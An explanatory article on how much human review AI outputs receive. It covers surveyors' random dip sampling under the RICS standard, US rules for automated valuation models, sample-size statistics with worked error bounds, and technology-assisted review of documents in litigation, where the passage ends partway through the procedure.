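# Proportionate and exhaustive human review of AI outputs

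## What it means to review AI output, and how much can be reviewed

Human review of AI output means that a person checks something an AI system has produced, such as a property valuation, a legal citation, a shortlist of job applicants, a reading of a breast X-ray or computer code. Organisations that use AI this way usually promise that someone will check its work, but they mean very different things by this. Some have a person read every output before anyone uses it, while others have people read only a sample or the outputs that look risky.

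The choice matters because AI multiplies outputs while the time of the people qualified to judge them stays roughly fixed. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI. By April 2026, the volume of proposed code changes had reached 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers had reached 1.5 times its earlier level. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting. This company had generous AI budgets and pushed adoption hard, so most firms probably have a milder version of the problem. The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise,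 although reversals are a crude measure that misses many defects.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI in fields where errors are costly, reduces the difficulty to one inequality. Let V be the number of outputs that need review in some period, L the reviewer time that each needs at the depth the institution requires, and C the reviewer time available. Then, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) has it, substantive review is possible only if

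V × L ≤ C.

When V × L exceeds C, reviewers either leave some outputs unread or read each one less thoroughly, and both lower the chance of catching an error. Training, hiring and better tools all raise C, but more slowly than AI can raise V. Managers can worsen the shortfall by budgeting for AI licences before they budget for checking. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) observes that companies often do this, which moves the backlog from writers to reviewers.

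Software can do part of the checking, but this helps only up to a point. In the economic model of *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), if software can do 20% of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. That share falls as output grows, even if the AI's error rate stays the same. There is little evidence from practice. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of software developers, found no support for the idea that using AI to review removes the difficulty with volume. Its correlations cannot establish cause, and its interviews hint that teams turn to AI review because they are overloaded. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues from theory that as automation gets cheaper and expert checking gets more expensive, firms will tend to use unchecked output rather than slow down.

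### Exhaustive and proportionate review

Exhaustive review means a person checks every output before anyone uses it. Under proportionate review, the amount of checking varies with the risk, volume and use of the outputs, so some may go unread.

Reviewers can choose which outputs to check in several ways. They can draw a random sample, which surveyors call a dip sample, and use it to judge the quality of the whole. They can also triage, sorting outputs by estimated risk and giving the riskier ones more human attention, a method researchers have tested on the reading of breast X-rays. An organisation can also review on complaint, checking an output only after someone objects to it. This is the cheapest method, but it finds only errors that the people affected can recognise and have some means of contesting.

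The right method depends on the purpose of the review. A review can be meant to correct a particular output, or to estimate how reliable the system is so that someone can decide whether to keep using it. People easily confuse these purposes because a person reading an output may do a little of both.

Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 letters and a reviewer reads 50 at random, correcting any mistakes in those 50 and leaving the other 950 unchanged. This corrects very little, but it gives quite a good estimate of the error rate in the whole batch, since letters picked by chance tend to resemble the rest. If the reviewer instead reads only the letters sorted as risky, and the sorting works, those letters hold more than their share of the errors. Reading them corrects a lot, but their error rate overstates the rate in the batch. Complaints are a poor guide to reliability too, because nobody knows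 how many errors drew no complaint.

Exhaustive review can in principle serve both purposes, but only as far as reviewers notice what is wrong. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, distinguishes sampling risk from nonsampling risk in its audit sampling standard, *AS 2315*. Sampling risk comes from examining only part of the whole, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Nonsampling risk covers everything else that can go wrong, including an auditor failing to recognise a fault in a document they examine. An auditor can therefore examine every transaction and still miss a material misstatement. For AI output, the corresponding measure is the detection rate, which is the share of reviewed wrong outputs that the reviewer notices.

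### IOSCO's four levels of human involvement

Regulators tend to ask who has the power to stop an output. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), through which the world's securities regulators coordinate, issued a toolkit for supervising AI in capital markets on 25 May 2026. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026), a legal blog post, describes the tools as non-binding. A bulletin on the legal-commentary site Mondaq sets out the toolkit's four levels of human involvement, and each implies a different kind of review.

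With a "human-in-control", the system cannot act on its output, and a person decides whether to use it. Whoever uses the output is the natural reviewer, and an output that nobody uses needs no review. With a "human-in-the-loop", the system acts only if a person approves, which implies exhaustive review, at least in principle, because every output waits for someone's decision. With a "human-on-the-loop", the system acts unless a person disapproves. It therefore acts on outputs nobody has read, so the overseer needs triage or alerts to know which outputs to check, and must check them in time to object. When the human is "out-of-the-loop", the system acts with no human involvement, and people can only check outputs afterwards, by random sample or in response to complaints.

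The effect of human review depends on when it happens. According to a commentary on Mondaq, approval in advance may prevent an action, whereas review after a message has been sent or a transaction completed can at best detect the error and limit the damage.

None of these levels determines how carefully a person reviews the outputs. A person in the loop may approve everything, and one reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer, or to miss what the machine missed, despite contrary evidence. IOSCO warns that human overseers may be prone to it. So a system with a person on the loop and good triage could well leave fewer errors uncorrected than one with a person in the loop who has no time to review carefully.

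Some financial firms doubt that humans can stay in the loop at all once AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, become common. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026* (2026) records that several participants at the Bank's roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025 wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on the effects a system may have. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), a member of the Bank's industry consortium on AI suggested in February 2026 that errors may become so hard to detect that firms will have to monitor a system's components in real time rather than its outputs. These are opinions, many from firms that would save money on lighter review. But the difficulty is real, because a person who approves an agent's objective has not approved the data it consults or the records it changes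 along the way.

How much human involvement is enough depends on the stakes. In a March 2025 report, IOSCO repeated its earlier list of factors to consider in judging proportionality: the activity, its complexity, the risk profile, the system's degree of autonomy, and the possible effect on clients and markets.

### A worked example

In this invented example, an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. The institution can have people read all 1,000 at 10 minutes each, or pick 200 and have people spend 20 minutes on each. Reviewers notice 70% of the errors they come across at the faster pace and 90% at the slower one.

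| What people read | Reviewer hours | Wrong outputs among those read | Wrong outputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 167 | 20 | 14 |
| Riskiest 200, strong triage | 67 | 16 | about 14 |
| Riskiest 200, weak triage | 67 | 10 | 9 |
| Random 200 | 67 | about 4 | about 4 |

With strong triage, the institution catches as many errors as it would by reading everything, in 40% of the time. With weak triage, it misses more than half of the errors. To match reading everything, the share of errors that triage sends to reviewers, times 90%, must reach 70%. Triage must therefore send them about 78% of the errors, or 16 of the 20.

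The case for triage depends largely on reviewers catching a larger share of errors when they have fewer outputs to review. If the extra ten minutes bring no improvement and reviewers still notice only 70% of errors, even strong triage catches just 11. If reviewers could instead maintain a 90% rate through all 1,000 outputs, they would catch 18, and triage would have to put every error into the pile of 200 to match that.

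An institution may also have too little time to spend ten minutes on every output. Suppose it has only 67 hours of reviewer time. Exhaustive review then allows four minutes per output, so the 70% detection rate, which assumed ten, no longer applies. At that pace, reviewing everything would beat weak triage only if reviewers still noticed more than 45% of the errors.

How much to review also depends on how much harm a missed error would do. Compared with weak triage, reading everything takes 100 more hours and catches five more errors, so each extra error caught takes 20 hours of a qualified person's time. That time is well spent if the error is an overlooked tumour, but not if it is a clumsy phrase in an internal memo. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, treats the decision to check as a similar balance between checking time and expected loss, and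 tests this on an AI reviewer. When a full check took 27 minutes and skipping it carried an expected loss of 30 minutes, 54% of the reviews covered every line. Almost every review in the experiment checked everything or nothing. The experiment used one AI model and is not evidence of how people behave.

The comparison depends on how many errors triage left in the unread outputs, which is the hardest number to obtain. An AI system's own confidence scores may be unreliable for sorting outputs. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, cautions that the scores in its own routing procedure were not a validated measure of confidence in the final answer. The direct way to estimate the remaining errors is to read a random sample of the unread outputs. Reading 80 of the 800 at 20 minutes each would take another 27 hours and, even with perfect detection, would turn up an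 average of one wrong output if triage was weak and 0.4 if it was strong. That difference is too small to detect in one batch, so an institution would have to sample many batches to learn whether its triage was weak or strong.

### Accountability when review is diffused

Being accountable for an output means having to answer for it and bear the consequences if it is wrong. The accountable person or body need not have read it. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), the standard from the surveyors' professional body, lets firms sample high-volume outputs but holds them accountable for each one. IOSCO likewise keeps responsibility for financial products with the firm, whatever technology the firm uses. The link between the accountable person and any actual checking can be lost in three quite different ways.

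When several people review the same output, each may rely on the others to check it. A junior employee may skim a draft because a senior colleague will sign it, while the senior colleague signs because the junior has checked it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each person makes less effort or feels less responsible when several share a task. Experiments on shared checking have tried to measure it. AI agents add more steps and parties to the process. The Mondaq commentary describes a workflow in which a user starts the task, an agent plans and executes it, a vendor changes the underlying model, and a reviewer sees only the final result. Adding "human oversight" to a description of that workflow does not specify which person oversees which action.

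A single reviewer may also face too many outputs. Someone who has to clear 300 items in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, and may have formal authority to reject any of them but not enough time to form a view. The likely result is nominal review, or rubber-stamping, in which a person approves an output without considering whether it is right. UK data protection law calls the opposite "meaningful human involvement", in which a person with competence and authority considers a decision and can change it before it applies. An approval record may not distinguish the two, because it may show that someone clicked "approve" without showing what they looked at. Adding a second approver does little for a reviewer in this position, who needs more time per item or fewer items.

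Finally, perhaps nobody saw the output that failed. The AI company Anthropic is an extreme case. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which relies on the company's voluntary reporting, its monitoring systems flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. Only one or two transcripts in every thousand are flagged, so people review about 0.0001% of the activity, or less. A less extreme example comes from public software projects for AI research, where *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that code changes with traceable AI use typically got human review less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors account for much of it.

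Every form of proportionate review leaves some outputs unread on purpose, so an unread output does not necessarily mean that anyone was careless. If an unread output contains an error, no reviewer can be asked why they missed it, but whoever chose the sample size or triage threshold can be asked to defend that choice, provided the organisation knows who that was. *Beyond accuracy* recommends that providers and public bodies record who justifies the assessment of a system, who can scrutinise it, and what triggers action.

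## Surveyors and property valuations: checking a random sample

The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) is a professional body whose members value property, inspect buildings and manage construction costs. Its standard on AI took effect on 9 March 2026 and binds members and regulated firms worldwide. When AI materially affects a surveyor's work, the standard normally requires someone to judge the reliability of each output and write that judgement down. When AI produces outputs automatically or in large numbers, a firm can check a random sample instead.

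The standard deals with professional conduct and contains little about technique, but it is mandatory wherever it uses the word "must". RICS takes it into account in disciplinary proceedings, and courts are likely to do the same. A firm that samples too little may therefore learn only after a complaint that it did not meet the standard.

### Judging a single output

The duty to judge an output applies only if the output has a "material impact" on the surveying service. Under Pullinger and Rowlands's standard, this depends on whether the output can influence the service and, if so, how. The standard's examples are a summary of documents that a surveyor relies on in a report, text that makes up a significant part of an opinion, and a recommendation about which part of a building to investigate for a fault. A firm that decides its use of AI has a material impact must record that decision and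 its reasons.

Software that books meeting rooms would normally fall below the threshold, but other office software may not. RICS's *Responsible use of AI*, a page of guidance and frequently asked questions, mentions customer service chatbots and assistants that draft emails to clients. The firm first judges whether a use has a material impact, but RICS's Regulatory Tribunal makes the final decision. RICS deliberately kept the threshold loose, and after consulting on a draft in spring 2025 it decided that firms need only record the uses that have a material impact. So a firm that wrongly treats a use as immaterial may leave no record of having considered it.

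Above the threshold, members and firms must apply professional judgement, which the standard defines as knowledge, skills, experience and professional scepticism. Their written decision has to cover:

- any assumptions they made
- their main concerns about reliability, including the reliability of the underlying data
- the reason for each concern, and whether anything could lessen it
- the effect of these concerns on the output as a whole, with a conclusion on whether they can reasonably use it for its intended purpose.

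If they conclude that they cannot, they must tell the client in writing and give their reasons, at least in summary.

Sawhney, Storey and Bagust, three RICS staff members, wrote in a July 2026 commentary that an AI system can summarise a lease quickly but miss how an unusual break clause, which lets one side end the lease early, affects the client. The surveyor has to decide whether the summary is reliable and find what it leaves out, which requires knowing what leases usually contain and probably opening the lease itself.

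An "appropriately qualified and named surveyor" must prepare the written decision or supervise its preparation, and must accept responsibility for its use. Some respondents to the consultation thought that valuers' existing sign-off procedures or a clear disclaimer would be enough. RICS's *Response to consultation on the Responsible use of AI professional standard* (2025) rejects disclaimers as wholly inappropriate. It argues that a sign-off makes the signing surveyor more responsible for being informed and taking part in the process. Naming the surveyor also gives the client someone who can explain the decision.

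Review can still be nominal. A junior colleague can do the reading while the named surveyor supervises, and a busy firm could paste the same list of concerns into every decision. Still, writing reasons on a form is harder to do without thinking than clicking "approve", and it leaves a record that a tribunal can examine.

### The exception for automated and high-volume outputs

Section 4.2 of the standard ends with an exception for firms that use AI to automate outputs or produce them in high volume. In these cases, it is "generally neither necessary nor proportionate to scrutinise each output" and write a decision about it. Members and firms must instead take randomised dip samples at regular intervals, and firms "remain accountable for each output". The consultation draft already included this exception. *AI-dentifying risks* (Cusack and Wherry, 2025), a law firm's note on that draft, described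 a "carve out" for high-volume work that came with random sampling.

Volume or automation triggers the exception, whatever the stakes. Some respondents asked RICS for a more risk-based approach, with less paperwork for low-risk tools. RICS's working group replied that this would be "too subjective" and would "disable effective regulation". The group believed the material-impact threshold already limited the standard to high-risk uses.

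Somewhat oddly, a surveyor who has AI summarise one routine lease must write a decision about the summary, while a firm that has AI summarise 5,000 leases may leave nearly all the summaries unread, although any one could contain an expensive mistake. One argument for the exception is that 5,000 written decisions would probably be mostly boilerplate, and the firm would learn more about its system from a well-drawn sample. This is persuasive when the leases are much alike, but less so when they vary. The word "generally" allows for cases where someone should still read everything, but the standard gives no examples.

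One respondent asked whether the provisions on reliance and assurance could cope with the potential scale of the task. The working group discussed the comment, but its published replies on section 4.2 do not address it. The problem may have seemed remote in 2025. Of those who answered RICS's question about their own use of AI, 36% did not use it to provide surveying services and another 53% used only generic tools such as ChatGPT. The whole consultation had only 71 respondents, so these figures are only a rough guide.

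For property valuations, another set of RICS rules limits the exception considerably. An automated valuation model (AVM) is a computer program that estimates a property's value from data such as past sales. RICS's *AI or Automated Valuation Model* (2025) points out that an AVM figure does not comply with the Red Book, which contains RICS's valuation standards, unless a valuer has applied professional judgement to it. A firm presumably cannot generate 5,000 AVM figures, read 60 and present all 5,000 as Red Book valuations. Sampling suits figures used for other purposes, such as a rough screen of a large portfolio.

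RICS's *AVMs*, a case study, adds that in high-risk work, which includes valuations that inform lending decisions, AVMs should only support the valuation process. It also notes that mortgage lenders commonly use AVMs for remortgages and low-risk loans. Lenders therefore account for much of the actual use of AVMs, and RICS does not regulate lenders as such.

### What the exception leaves open

The standard does not specify a sample size or how many outputs make a high volume. "Regular intervals" could mean every week or every year. The standard does not define an error or limit the share of errors that a firm may tolerate. It also does not specify what a firm must do if it finds errors in its sample. The firm might correct those outputs and carry on, check the rest of the batch, tell its clients, or stop using the system. The standard also does not specify whether the firm must take its sample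 before the outputs reach clients, when it could still hold back a bad batch.

Some of this is understandable, because a single sample size could hardly suit house valuations, building surveys and cost plans alike. RICS's working group declined to include ranges of uncertainty in the written decision because views on acceptable ranges were still changing, and it rejected compulsory outside audits as too onerous and costly. RICS also plans to publish separate guidance for valuers later in 2026. RICS's *AI in real estate valuation* outlines the guidance's scope, which includes verifying information that valuers obtain with AI tools, but does not mention sampling.

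Each firm has to choose its own numbers, which it can record in its AI policy and risk register. The standard requires the policy to state how human judgement interacts with AI, and gives dip samples as an example. The firm must update the register at least every quarter. The register must cover erroneous outputs, including how likely they are, how the firm plans to manage them, and its "risk appetite", meaning the level of risk it will accept. The firm could state a tolerable error rate there, but a red, amber or green rating without a number would also comply.

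It is less clear whether a named person is still accountable for an unread output. The requirement to name a surveyor applies to the written decision. Where the exception removes that decision, no surveyor has to be named, and the standard holds the firm accountable. RICS's frequently asked questions repeat that firms are accountable for every output, "even if there isn't scrutiny of each one". Individuals still have one duty, because a summary from RICS applies the section on outputs, including dip samples, to members as well as firms. A surveyor could therefore breach the standard by failing to sample, even if no surveyor is personally responsible for a particular output outside the sample.

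Clients can ask for written information about the firm's decisions on an output's reliability, and for an output that no one read, the firm could probably only describe its sampling and the results. It would help to name a surveyor for each batch, who would approve the definition of an error and the sample size, and sign the results. The standard does not require this, but firms already have to set out the roles, responsibilities and liabilities of everyone who uses AI, so naming a surveyor would take little extra work.

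### How RICS and practitioners describe the duty

RICS's later commentary is less precise than the standard. Sawhney and colleagues write that, under the standard, scrutinising every high-volume output "is neither necessary nor proportionate", but they omit the standard's qualifier "generally". A firm that relied on the commentary could conclude that high volume always excuses it from reading every output. They also write that "the surveyor remains accountable even as the work speeds up", although in the previous sentence they correctly quote the standard's statement that firms remain accountable. They may be using "surveyor" loosely to mean the profession, but whether the individual or the firm is accountable matters a good deal to an employee whose firm has sent out thousands of unread outputs. The standard's wording prevails because a commentary does not amend it.

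The commentary's main argument also fits awkwardly with sampling. According to the commentary, an AI output becomes advice only when a surveyor uses judgement to interpret it. On that view, an output that nobody read is not advice, even if a client receives it and acts on it. One possible reply is that surveyors exercise judgement when they choose the system and design the sample. That is real professional work, but it will not reveal an unusual break clause in a lease that nobody checked.

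Some practitioners recommend a stricter rule. In April 2026, Stockdale, Miah and McCaffrey of the consultancy McBains published advice on the standard in the trade magazine *Building*. They want firms to encourage staff to use AI, but say it is important that "every output is reviewed" before it reaches a client. Their article does not mention the sampling exception. *The responsible use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in real estate valuation* (Sellars, 2026), a conference abstract that emphasises surveyors' ultimate responsibility, does not mention it either.

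The McBains article is advice from one firm and does not measure what surveyors do. It may also be about a different kind of work. The uses it mentions include analysing data and producing summaries, and a surveyor relying on a summary has to read it anyway. A firm that generates thousands of figures overnight would lose most of the time it saved if it followed the same advice. Firms are free to go beyond RICS's minimum, and the McBains rule seems sensible for small quantities of work.

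### The US rule on automated valuation models

In the United States, federal law requires random sampling for the automated valuation models (AVMs) that lenders use in mortgage decisions. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, required regulators to write quality control standards for these models. Six federal agencies published a final rule in August 2024, and Mayer Brown's *Mortgage Originators and Secondary Market Participants Take Note* (2025) confirms that it took effect on 1 October 2025.

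The rule applies when a lender uses an AVM to help decide whether, and on what terms, to make or change a mortgage on someone's main home. It also covers certain decisions by firms that turn mortgages into securities. Using an AVM only to monitor existing loans falls outside it. Institutions within its scope must have policies and control systems to ensure that their AVMs meet standards designed to:

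- give users good grounds to trust the estimates
- stop anyone from tampering with the data
- keep conflicts of interest out as far as possible
- "require random sample testing and reviews"
- keep valuations within the laws against discrimination.

Congress specified the first four, and the agencies added nondiscrimination under a power to include other factors.

Like RICS, the agencies left the details to the institutions. The Federal Register's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024) explains that institutions can set controls to suit their size, complexity and risk profile, and the risk of the transactions involved. RICS, by contrast, had thought risk too subjective to regulate. Most of those who commented on the agencies' proposal supported giving institutions this flexibility.

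The agencies were firmer about who has to comply. Some commenters wanted the rule to apply to the companies that build AVMs, since lenders have no control over how the models work. The agencies replied that the law applies to lenders and issuers of securities, who can get help from vendors and outside testers but must still meet their own obligations. Under existing guidance for banks, too, using a third party does not reduce a bank's responsibility. A lender that buys its valuations from a vendor still has to make sure that someone tests a random sample.

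Pressure to change the wider rules on home valuation has grown since then. On 13 March 2026 an executive order directed the federal banking agencies to modernise their appraisal regulations. In August, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations give recommendations for improving home appraisal regulations* (2026), three banking and housing finance groups asked regulators to raise the appraisal exemption threshold for residential property from $400,000 to $625,000. They also asked regulators to let banks use automated tools for primary collateral review without prior approval. None of the recommendations in that article would remove the requirement for random samples. If regulators accept them, lenders may well value more homes by machine, which would make the samples more important.

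### What a clean sample shows

Neither RICS nor the US agencies give numbers, so a firm has to work out for itself how much it can conclude from a given sample. Suppose an AI system has produced 5,000 valuations, and a surveyor checks 60 of them, chosen at random, and finds nothing wrong.

Let p be the share of valuations in the whole batch that are wrong, and n the number the surveyor checks. The chance that any one check finds a sound valuation is 1 − p, so the chance that all n do is (1 − p)ⁿ. As p rises, a clean sample becomes less likely. Statisticians commonly draw the line where it would happen only 5% of the time:

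(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is roughly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n checks with no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. For 60 checks, that is 3/60, or 5%, which would be 250 of the 5,000 valuations. The exact calculation gives 4.9%, or about 244.

The 5% bound means that if 250 valuations were wrong, a random sample of 60 would still contain no errors about one time in twenty. It does not mean that 5% of the valuations are wrong, since the true figure could be zero. Nor does it mean there is a 95% chance that the error rate is below 5%, because that probability also depends on what the firm knew about the system beforehand.

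Lower error rates are much easier to miss. If 1% of the valuations are wrong, the batch contains 50 bad ones, and the surveyor has about a 55% chance (0.99⁶⁰) of drawing a sample of 60 that includes none of them.

| Valuations checked | Highest error rate compatible with a clean sample (95% bound) | Wrong valuations at that rate, out of 5,000 | Chance of finding at least one error if 1% are wrong |
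|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 475 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 244 | 45% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 99 | 78% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 50 | 95% |

The size of the batch hardly affects these percentages, provided the sample is a small part of it. Sixty clean checks give a bound of about 5% whether the batch holds 5,000 valuations or 500,000, although in the larger batch 5% would be 25,000 wrong valuations. A rule such as "check 1% of outputs" is therefore poor. In a batch of 500 it means five checks, and a clean result would be compatible with an error rate of about 45%. In a batch of 50,000 it means 500 checks, which, if clean, lower the bound to 0.6%.

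The firm has to decide what counts as a wrong valuation before anyone looks at the sample, or reviewers can explain away whatever they find. ATTOM (2026), a US property data company, reports that more than 80% of its new model's valuations came within 10% of the sale price, with a median error of 2.9%. These are the vendor's own figures. If a firm counted every miss of more than 10% as an error, a model like this could have an error rate of nearly 20%, and a sample of 60 might contain 11 or 12 errors. If the firm counted only gross blunders, such as a figure based on the wrong house, the same sample might contain none. Either definition could be reasonable, depending on how the valuations are used. A remortgage also produces no sale price to compare with, so the benchmark will usually be another valuer's opinion, which is imprecise too.

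Reviewers miss errors too. If they notice only 70% of the wrong valuations they check, the bound after 60 clean checks rises from 4.9% to about 7%, or roughly 350 valuations. One likely reason they miss errors is automation bias, which Paul Beeston, a partner at the consultancy Rider Levett Bucknall, described at a RICS panel as the view that "it must be true because the computer says it's true". A reviewer could guard against it by valuing the property before seeing the AI's figure. This takes longer, but 60 independent valuations are probably more useful than 200 quick checks of a figure the reviewer has already seen.

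### Deciding in advance what counts as a bad sample

A sample becomes a proper test once the firm has decided what result it will accept. If the firm will tolerate an error rate of no more than 2%, it could check 149 valuations and accept the batch only if all are sound. A batch with 2% errors would then pass just 5% of the time.

Such a strict test also fails good systems. If only 0.5% of valuations were wrong, 149 checks would find at least one error slightly more than half the time. The firm could instead check 236 valuations and allow one error. This gives the same protection against a 2% error rate, and a system with a 0.5% error rate would pass about two-thirds of the time. The extra 87 checks mainly save the firm from investigating false alarms.

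Suppose the firm checked only 60 valuations and found one error. Its best estimate is that 1.7% of the batch, or about 83 valuations, is wrong. The 95% upper bound is 7.7%, or more than 380. Correcting only the one bad valuation would probably leave many more like it in the batch, so the useful next step is to find out what went wrong. If the system used faulty sales data for one town, someone can check every valuation in that town. If nobody can find a cause, the firm needs a larger sample and should hold back any valuations it has not yet sent out.

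### Stratified samples

Errors in valuations are unlikely to be evenly spread. RICS's case study says that AVMs are more reliable for standard, homogeneous properties, and that they typically do not account for a property's condition or particular features at scale. Suppose that 100 of the 5,000 properties are unusual, such as converted chapels or houses in very poor repair. A simple random sample of 60 will include 1.2 of them on average, and the chance that it includes none is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. That is also the chance that the surveyor would find no errors in the sample if the AI got all 100 of these valuations wrong and the rest right.

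Stratified sampling deals with this by dividing the batch into groups and drawing a random sample from each. The surveyor might check 20 of the 100 unusual properties and 40 of the 4,900 standard ones, which is still 60 checks. Say the AI has misvalued 30 of the unusual properties and 20 of the standard ones, or 1% of the whole batch. The simple sample has a 45% chance of including at least one error. The stratified sample has a more than 99.9% chance, because 20 checks in a group where 30% are wrong will almost certainly include one.

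The surveyor has to weight the results before describing the batch as a whole. Suppose the stratified sample turns up six errors among the 20 unusual properties and none among the 40 standard ones. Six errors in 60 checks looks like an error rate of 10%, but the sample deliberately contains far too many unusual properties. Unusual properties make up 2% of the batch and standard ones 98%, so the estimate is

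(0.02 × 30%) + (0.98 × 0%) = 0.6%

Splitting the sample this way weakens the check on standard properties. If a firm checks 40 of them instead of about 59 and finds no errors, the upper bound on their error rate is about 7% rather than 5%. A firm that can do more checks should keep 60 for the standard group and add 20 for the unusual one. Stratification also helps little if errors are evenly spread, or if the firm's records do not show which properties are unusual. Some AVMs produce a confidence rating with each value, and a firm could use these ratings to form the groups, but it would first have to test whether they reflect the accuracy of the values.

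Stratified sampling, like triage, gives more attention to outputs that look risky. It also includes a random sample of outputs that look safe, which reviewers would miss if triage had them read only the riskiest ones. If the firm is wrong about where the errors are, reviewers may discover this by checking that random sample.

### Rechecking after a change

A firm can combine samples taken at different times. If it checks 60 valuations a month and finds no errors for five months, it has made 300 clean checks, which lowers the upper bound to 1%. But this works only if the system, and the kind of property it values, stayed much the same throughout.

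Vendors can change a model without the customer doing anything. On 7 October 2026 Clear Capital (2026), a US valuation technology company, announced that its AVM would start using information from photographs about a property's condition and quality. Existing customers were to receive the update automatically from the next day. Until then the model had assumed average condition, which can lead it to overvalue a house in poor repair. The company reports that, in testing, 3.81% more valuations came within 10% of market value.

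Even if that figure is right, the updated model could be better on average but worse for some properties, perhaps those with old or flattering photographs. A customer's 300 clean checks of the earlier model would be good evidence about that model only, so the customer would need a new sample soon after the update, preferably with extra checks on the properties the change affects most. RICS's standard requires firms to record when they will next review each AI system, but the vendor may release an update before that date. A firm would do better to have its contract require the vendor to notify it of updates.

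The interval between samples also determines how long a fault can go undetected. If a firm produces 5,000 valuations a month and samples once a quarter, a fault that begins just after one sample can affect 15,000 valuations before the next one. Monthly samples of 60 would probably expose a serious fault much sooner. If 5% of valuations became wrong, the next sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one error. But a rise in the error rate from 0.5% to 1% could go unnoticed for many months.

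### The valuations nobody reads

Sampling corrects very few errors directly. If 50 of the 5,000 valuations are wrong, a surveyor who checks 300 at random would find only about three of them. With a random sample of 60, each wrong valuation has a 98.8% chance of being left out, however good the surveyor is.

People whose valuations were not sampled therefore benefit only if the sample leads the firm to act, for example by repairing the system or reading a whole group of outputs. This may be acceptable when the aim is to judge a process, as when lawyers sample the documents that a search has discarded. It is harder to accept when each output decides something important for one person, and at least one regulator rejects spot checks for some decisions about people.

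Under RICS's standard, a client who receives a wrong valuation that no surveyor read can still hold the firm to account. The firm's terms of engagement must explain how to contest the use of an AI system and how to seek redress. But the client first has to suspect that the valuation is wrong, and many people ask for a valuation because they do not know what the property is worth.

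## Disclosure of documents in lawsuits: sampling in place of reading everything

In a lawsuit, each side usually has to search its files and give the other side the relevant documents, including those that hurt its own case. English lawyers call this disclosure, and American lawyers call it discovery. A large case can involve millions of files. Since 2012 courts have let parties use software to find the documents most likely to matter and leave most of the others unread. Lawyers then check a random sample of what the software discarded. Researchers have compared this method with having people read every document.

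### The duty to search

Under US federal rules, an incomplete response to a document request counts as a failure to respond, but courts must limit searches whose burden outweighs their likely benefit, as Grossman and Cormack explain in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (2011). The lawyer responsible for the case must certify, after a reasonable inquiry, that each response follows the rules. Parties can withhold privileged documents, chiefly confidential communications with their lawyers. Since 2015, the definition of what a party can demand has also included proportionality, according to Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*. Proportionality depends on factors including the amount in dispute, the parties' resources and the importance of the documents to the issues.

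The English rules in force in 2016 required a "reasonable search". In *Pyrrho Investments Ltd v MWB Property Ltd*, the first English judgment to approve predictive coding software, Matthews (2016) listed the factors a court considers in deciding whether a search is reasonable: the number of documents, the complexity of the case, the ease and expense of retrieving a document, and the likely significance of what the search would find.

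In *Pyrrho*, one company's back-up tapes held 17.6 million files, and removing duplicates left 3.1 million. Thirty people, each reading one file a minute, would need about a year to read them all. Matthews put the cost at at least several million pounds. American figures are scarce, but Ahmadia and colleagues cite a case in which handling 322,524 documents cost about $792,000, or roughly $2.45 each.

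### Recall and precision

Lawyers judge a search by two measures:

Recall = relevant documents found ÷ all relevant documents in the collection

Precision = relevant documents found ÷ all documents identified as relevant

Suppose a collection contains 1,000 relevant documents, and a party hands over 1,200 documents, of which 800 are relevant. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 67%. It could reach 100% recall by handing over the whole collection, but its opponent would then have to search through the irrelevant material.

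Unlike the detection rate, recall also falls when the missed document is one that nobody opened.

Both measures assume that somebody knows which documents are relevant, but reviewers often disagree. In one study that Grossman and Cormack describe, two professional teams read the same 5,000 documents from a merger inquiry. Of the documents that at least one team marked relevant, both teams marked only 28%. Researchers usually deal with this by treating one senior person's decisions as correct, so recall partly measures agreement with that person.

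### How technology-assisted review works

In technology-assisted review, software learns from lawyers' decisions about some documents and applies them to the rest. The version in *Pyrrho*, which lawyers call predictive coding, runs roughly like this:

1. The parties agree whose files to include, which dates and keywords to use, and how much error they will tolerate. Files with too little text for the software go to people instead.
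2. A senior lawyer who knows the case reads a representative sample, in *Pyrrho*, about 1,600 to 1,800 documents, and marks each one relevant or irrelevant.
3. The software analyses the language of those documents, then scores and classifies all the others.
4. People review samples of the results without seeing the software's decisions. A senior reviewer settles any disagreements, and the corrections go back into the software.
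5. The lawyers repeat the sampling until disagreements fall to the agreed level, which usually takes at least four rounds.

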